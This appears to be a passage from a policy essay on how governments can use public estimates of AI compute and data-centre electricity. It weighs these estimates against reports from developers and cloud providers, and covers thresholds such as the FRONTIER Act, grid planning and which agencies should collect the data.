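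Public data are much less useful for judging need. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that public sources rarely give a full inventory of private clusters or show how busy they are. A ministry can learn more from its own records of applications for computing time. If ABCI 3.0 were busy 80% of the time, it would provide about 43 million chip-hours a year. If researchers asked for only 30 million, a second machine would be hard to justify, even if the country ranked very low in international comparisons.

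The closest example of such estimates informing a real policy decision is the Oxford researchers' briefing of the British Parliament. They estimate that Britain hosts forty times as much AI compute as it controls. No plausible error would close that gap, so the figures are good enough to show that Britain depends on foreign companies. The figures don't show how much public money would be worth spending to reduce that dependence.

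### Planning the grid

National electricity planning already relies on estimates. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2024) used Berkeley Lab's first estimate to warn that data centres' energy use would double or triple by 2028. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives Congress a figure from the same estimate, 176 TWh for 2023. This is a reasonable use of the data because the country would need many new power plants in either case, though more if energy use tripled.

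Local planning needs better figures, because a transformer that is too large in one county does not make up for one that is too small in another. Utilities have the applications that developers file for grid connections, which the public lacks, but these can be badly inflated. The chief executive of the power company Vistra says speculation by developers has led to overstated connection queues across the country, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

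The Department of Energy has told federal regulators that it would help to track continuously whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Planners could do part of this tracking cheaply with satellite images. At Abilene, builders started clearing land 16 months before the first building opened, so a planner who sees uncleared land a year before a 500 MW site is due to open has good reason to doubt the date.

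Images and annual totals don't help grid operators prepare for sudden changes in demand. ARI reports that data centres switching to backup power have cut demand by about 1,500 MW at once, both in Texas and on the grid that serves the eastern United States. A training run can also make a site's demand jump or fall in less than a second. To prepare for these changes, operators need meter readings and technical models from data centre owners.

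### Deciding whom a rule covers

Public data are much better suited to helping lawmakers choose a compute threshold than to working out who is above it. The European Commission needed training compute figures for only eight models to set its threshold for general-purpose AI, and Epoch AI's list of larger models shows roughly how many a higher threshold would cover.

A bill now before the US Congress would use money as well as compute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It then sorts the developers of such models by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months:

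| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Outsiders can look up a listed company's revenue, but its development spending is harder to determine. The bill counts spending on training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but does not mention running models for customers, which uses the same chips. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $7.2 billion in 2025, of which inference probably accounted for 13% to 38%. That leaves $4.5–6.3 billion for development, before salaries. Anthropic was therefore well above the $1 billion threshold at the end of 2025, but its 2025 compute spending alone does not show whether it had passed $10 billion over three years.

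Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. In Epoch AI's median forecast, the largest training run grows 21-fold in two years, so the number of covered models could change greatly between reviews. Public counts of these models would help the Under Secretary decide when to hold a review early.

### Checking what companies declare

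Outside estimates can reveal large misstatements of compute but not small ones. Suppose a developer tells the European Commission that it used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, and news reports say that 20,000 H100s worked on the model for 90 days. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, those chips would have performed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 12 times the declared figure, so the Commission would have good reason to ask for the records even if the estimate were three times too high. If the developer had declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP when it had actually used 1.2 × 10^25, no outsider would have noticed.

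Electricity claims are difficult to check because companies publish little about their use. ARI cites a 2024 study of 13 major AI data centre operators, which found that only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the company, so Amazon's total, for example, could include its grocery stores.

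In March 2026, US senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley urged the Energy Information Administration (EIA) to require annual energy-use reports from data centres and other large users, in a letter published by Sen. Warren's office (2026). One purpose is to check whether technology companies keep their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs, according to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Sen. Warren's office, 2026). Estimates would be a poor substitute for measurements here, because a dispute over a utility bill can depend on a difference of a few per cent.

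### Warning of a jump in capacity

For early warning, a government needs to detect changes quickly, and a constant percentage error in the estimates does little harm. If an analyst overestimates the number of chips by 20% every quarter, the estimated growth rate is still correct.

Errors that change from quarter to quarter are a bigger problem than constant ones. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the computing power of newly sold chips rises by about 26% a quarter. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Hopper chips in the third quarter of 2024 runs from 15% below the median to 18% above it. If two successive quarters had independent errors of that size, true growth could be anywhere from zero to about 58% when measured growth is 26%. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because some errors are the same in both quarters and cancel out. But a government that reacted to one surprising quarter would still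 raise many false alarms.

Sales figures are available before most of the chips start running, and construction is visible even earlier, but neither shows a transfer of existing capacity. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in May 2026, it gained about 280,000 H100e without anyone making or installing a chip. Only the contract or a report to the government could have revealed that transfer in advance.

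Federal Reserve staff have used Epoch AI's data to compare countries' AI computing, which is a form of monitoring but not a warning system. The clearest official warning so far was about electricity. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation issued its highest level of alert about data centres and other computing loads. ARI reports that the alert came after the trouble had started, and that the corporation's first recommendation to grid companies was to collect "detailed" information about these loads.

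### A site near a 100 MW line

Suppose a rule applies to data centres with more than 100 MW of IT power, and an analyst estimates that a site has 120 MW. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Assume that the errors are centred on the truth and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The middle 80% of a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations to either side, so:

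standard deviation = ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28 = 0.263

chance that the site is above 100 MW = Φ(ln(120 ÷ 100) ÷ 0.263) = Φ(0.69) = 76%

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The same calculation for other estimates gives:

| Estimated IT power | Chance that the true value is above 100 MW |
| --- | --- |
| 65 MW | 5% |
| 100 MW | 50% |
| 120 MW | 76% |
| 140 MW | 90% |
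| 154 MW | 95% |
| 184 MW | 99% |

These chances are somewhat too high because the calculation assumes that large and small sites are equally common. If the number of sites above a given size halves whenever the size doubles, a site estimated at 120 MW is more likely to be a smaller one that the analyst overestimated than a larger one that the analyst underestimated. Its chance of being above the line falls to 67%, and the estimate needed for a 95% chance rises to about 165 MW.

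The bell curve also makes large errors look too rare. It implies that an estimate should be off by a factor of four only about once in ten million times. But the database has fewer than 100 sites, and Epoch AI's first estimate for one of them, Microsoft's Wisconsin site, was four times too high before the researchers caught the error.

A careless definition of a site's power could cause as much trouble as an error in the estimate. If 120 MW is the power of the whole facility and the peak PUE is 1.4, the site has only 86 MW of IT power and is below the threshold.

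An estimate of 120 MW is more than enough to justify an inquiry. A written answer might cost about as much as a response to EIA's planned survey, which comes to about $830 per data centre at the agency's own rates, based on figures in Voltgrid News. A regulator who wanted to miss few sites could write to the owner of every site estimated at 65 MW or more.

The regulator should not fine owners on the basis of an estimate alone. If it fined every owner whose site was estimated at 120 MW, about one in four fines would be wrong, and even at 154 MW one in 20 would be. It should use the estimate as grounds to request design documents and meter readings, and base any decision on those. It could fairly penalise an owner who refused to answer or gave a false answer, since neither offence depends on the estimate being right.

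The same errors have little effect on the estimated number of sites over 100 MW. With the distribution of sizes assumed above, that number would be less than 4% too high, because sites wrongly left out offset most of those wrongly included. A legislature can therefore trust the number of sites on a list much more than the classification of any one site near 100 MW.

### Reporting by developers and cloud providers

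The central proposal of *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is that compute providers should keep records on their largest AI customers and check some of what those customers do, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Most of the necessary records already exist, because providers bill customers according to how many chips they rent and for how long. Even a customer who gives a false name can hardly falsify the hours they pay for.

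A provider can use a customer's bill and the hardware formula for training compute to calculate the most computing the customer could have done. This is an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may have split the time between several jobs. The limit is still enough to rule out nearly all customers as having trained a model with 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues calculate that this would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Using the H100's 16-bit peak speed and the same utilisation, the figure is about 38,000, but very few customers rent that many either.

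A developer could try to hide a large run by splitting it between cloud providers. If the developer rented 38,000 H100s from one provider for 45 days and then the same number from another, each provider would count only 5 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to monitor the rate of computing as well as the total. Both providers would then see a customer computing fast enough to pass 10^26 operations within 90 days.

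Telling training from other work is harder. Providers generally cannot look at a customer's code or data, but they can measure power use, chip activity and traffic between machines. In one test on a public dataset, software used such measurements to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. That may not be accurate enough, because if a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were reportable, a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing and investigating the doubtful cases.

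One weakness of the proposal, which matters more now than it did in 2024, is that a provider's report is independent evidence only if the provider and the developer are different companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, had about 48% of the compute of the five leading developers. Most of the rest belonged to groups that supply themselves, such as Google and Meta. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to such internal use too, but those reports would still come from the developer's own company. They also accept that customers could move to countries with weaker rules unless several governments acted together.

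The United States tried mandatory reporting under Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. Developers had to report large training runs, their security measures and the results of safety tests. Owners of clusters with fast networks and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters and their locations. The order also required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained models using more than 10^26 operations.

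The threshold for clusters was high, at about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed or 100,000 at 16-bit speed, so a cluster of 38,000 H100s could train a reportable model in 90 days without being reportable itself. The Commerce Department's draft rule for cloud providers, published in January 2024, was much broader. It would have required them to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Critics said this would invade privacy and put American providers at a disadvantage while doing little against cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the rule was still a draft.

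Apart from the EU's notification duty, the newer rules for developers provide little information about compute. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on frontier models, and all three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the White House was working on a voluntary review of new models but had not decided what counts as a frontier model.

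The FRONTIER Act would override much of the state legislation. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would have to register and undergo a yearly audit, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The summary lists no duty to report a model's training compute and no duties for cloud providers. The register would show which developers consider themselves covered, and outside estimates could help find others that should have registered.

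The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House sent it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In October, ARI proposed that developers should also have to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026), information that estimates of a company's chips cannot provide.

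Even a strict reporting duty would leave work for outside estimators, because reports and estimates fail in different places:

| Question | Public estimates | Developers' reports | Cloud providers' records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much compute went into one model? | Often a very wide range | A precise figure, including synthetic data | An upper limit for each customer |
| How busy are the chips? | Mostly unknown | Known | Known |
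| Has a developer understated its compute? | Visible only if the gap is large | Not visible | Visible if the developer rents its chips |
| How much capacity are foreign companies building? | Visible for many large sites | Missing if the law does not reach them | Missing if the law does not reach them |
| Does an unregistered owner have a large cluster? | Sometimes visible | Not visible | Not visible if the owner uses its own chips |

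### Secrecy, security and other objections

Companies treat details of their computing as trade secrets, with some reason. A rival who knew how many chips a developer had assigned to training could guess when the developer's next model was due. ARI answers that EIA can make the data anonymous and publish only totals. But totals give less protection when they cover few companies. If two companies own all the AI chips in a region, each can subtract its own number from the published total and learn the other's. EIA would have to merge such regions with others or withhold their totals.

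The need for secrecy is a weaker objection to reports that go only to a regulator. Heim and colleagues would have these reports cover only a few very large customers and include only information that reveals nothing about code or data. They add that privacy law protects people much more than it protects companies.

Publishing details of a site could also help spies and saboteurs. The location of a large campus is rarely much of a secret, since anyone can read the permits and look at the images. A list of which building contains which chips, who uses them and how the backup power works would be more dangerous. A government can collect exact figures and publish ranges. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets developers black out parts of their public reports to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But a confidential register would also be a target for theft, so it should contain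 no more than the regulator will use. Too much secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check what companies are doing. They could see that xAI had more gas turbines in Memphis than its permits covered only because both the permits and the photographs were public.

A government that relies on outside estimates also depends on a few organisations. Epoch AI supplies many of the figures that officials and journalists use. Its revisions can be large, as they were for Google's and Amazon's chips in early 2026, but its data are open to inspection. Berkeley Lab's report, by Smith and colleagues, has a Creative Commons Attribution licence, so anyone may reuse it with credit, but most of the input data are commercial. A ministry that pays for a similar study should negotiate the right to publish enough of the inputs for others to check the result, and should keep a copy of each version it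 uses.

Using companies' voluntary disclosures to monitor them may lead them to disclose less. Openness has been declining anyway, and there is no good evidence that outside estimates caused the decline. But if a regulator contacted only companies that published their chip numbers, companies would have a reason to stop publishing them. The regulator could reverse this incentive by using the upper end of the compute estimate until a company supplied its own figures. It would then treat Claude Opus 4, for example, as above 10^26 FLOP. This would be fair if the only consequence were a duty to answer questions.

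People also tend to drop the intervals and assumptions behind estimates when they repeat them. The Congressional Research Service describes the 176 TWh figure as approximate and names its source, but a reader of the summary could easily take it for a measurement. ARI compares a 2023 estimate of 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query with Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 0.3 watt-hours. The 2023 estimate assumed long exchanges, older chips running at full power and a model that used all its parameters for every word. For a billion queries a day, the two estimates give 1.1 and 0.11 TWh a year.

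Adding a range in a footnote is unlikely to solve this. An agency could make its finding harder to misquote by including the uncertainty in it, for example by writing that a site has a 76% chance of being above the legal threshold instead of giving its power as 120 MW.

### Who should do the work

Energy agencies have a head start, at least in the United States, where EIA is also a statistical office. Its planned survey would take data centres 12,200 hours a year, valued at $1.16 million in the survey notice, according to Voltgrid News. This does not include the agency's own costs. A question about the number and model of AI chips would add little to the cost for data centres. If it took each of the 1,400 sites another hour, it would add about $133,000 a year.

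EIA would collect companies' answers under a 2018 confidentiality law that reserves such data for statistical use. This probably makes companies more willing to answer honestly, but it would also prevent an AI regulator from using a site's answers against its owner. EIA is also deliberately slow. It told Warren that voluntary pilots were the cheapest way to find out which questions would produce good data, and that the pilot results would not count as official statistics.

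In countries without such an agency, the general statistical office could add questions on AI chips to its surveys of business investment. This could help it find universities and mid-sized companies that satellite searches miss. The office would have to survey all of the largest owners rather than a sample, because when a few companies own most of the chips, leaving one out can make the total badly wrong.

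An AI regulator is best suited to receive reports on training compute and cloud providers' records, because it can demand evidence and act on individual answers. But the Commission's AI safety unit is small, so counting data centres takes staff time away from examining models.

Outside institutes can publish quickly and cover foreign countries, but they cannot require anyone to answer their questions. Because they have no stake in a regulator's earlier decisions, they are useful for checking official figures.

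The most practical division of work is for the energy agency to count sites and chips, the AI regulator to collect figures on models and large cloud customers, and an outside institute to estimate foreign capacity and check the official totals. The law would have to let the regulator ask owners directly for site data that the statisticians must keep confidential.

The US government has built this kind of system quickly before. According to ARI, when Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in 1973, the government had no credible energy statistics of its own and depended on what the industry chose to report. Congress set up an agency to collect the data and, in 1976, the office that became EIA. The first full survey of data centres will not start before 2027. Until then, and for any country that has not begun a survey, paying an institute to publish open estimates is the quickest way to get usable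 figures.
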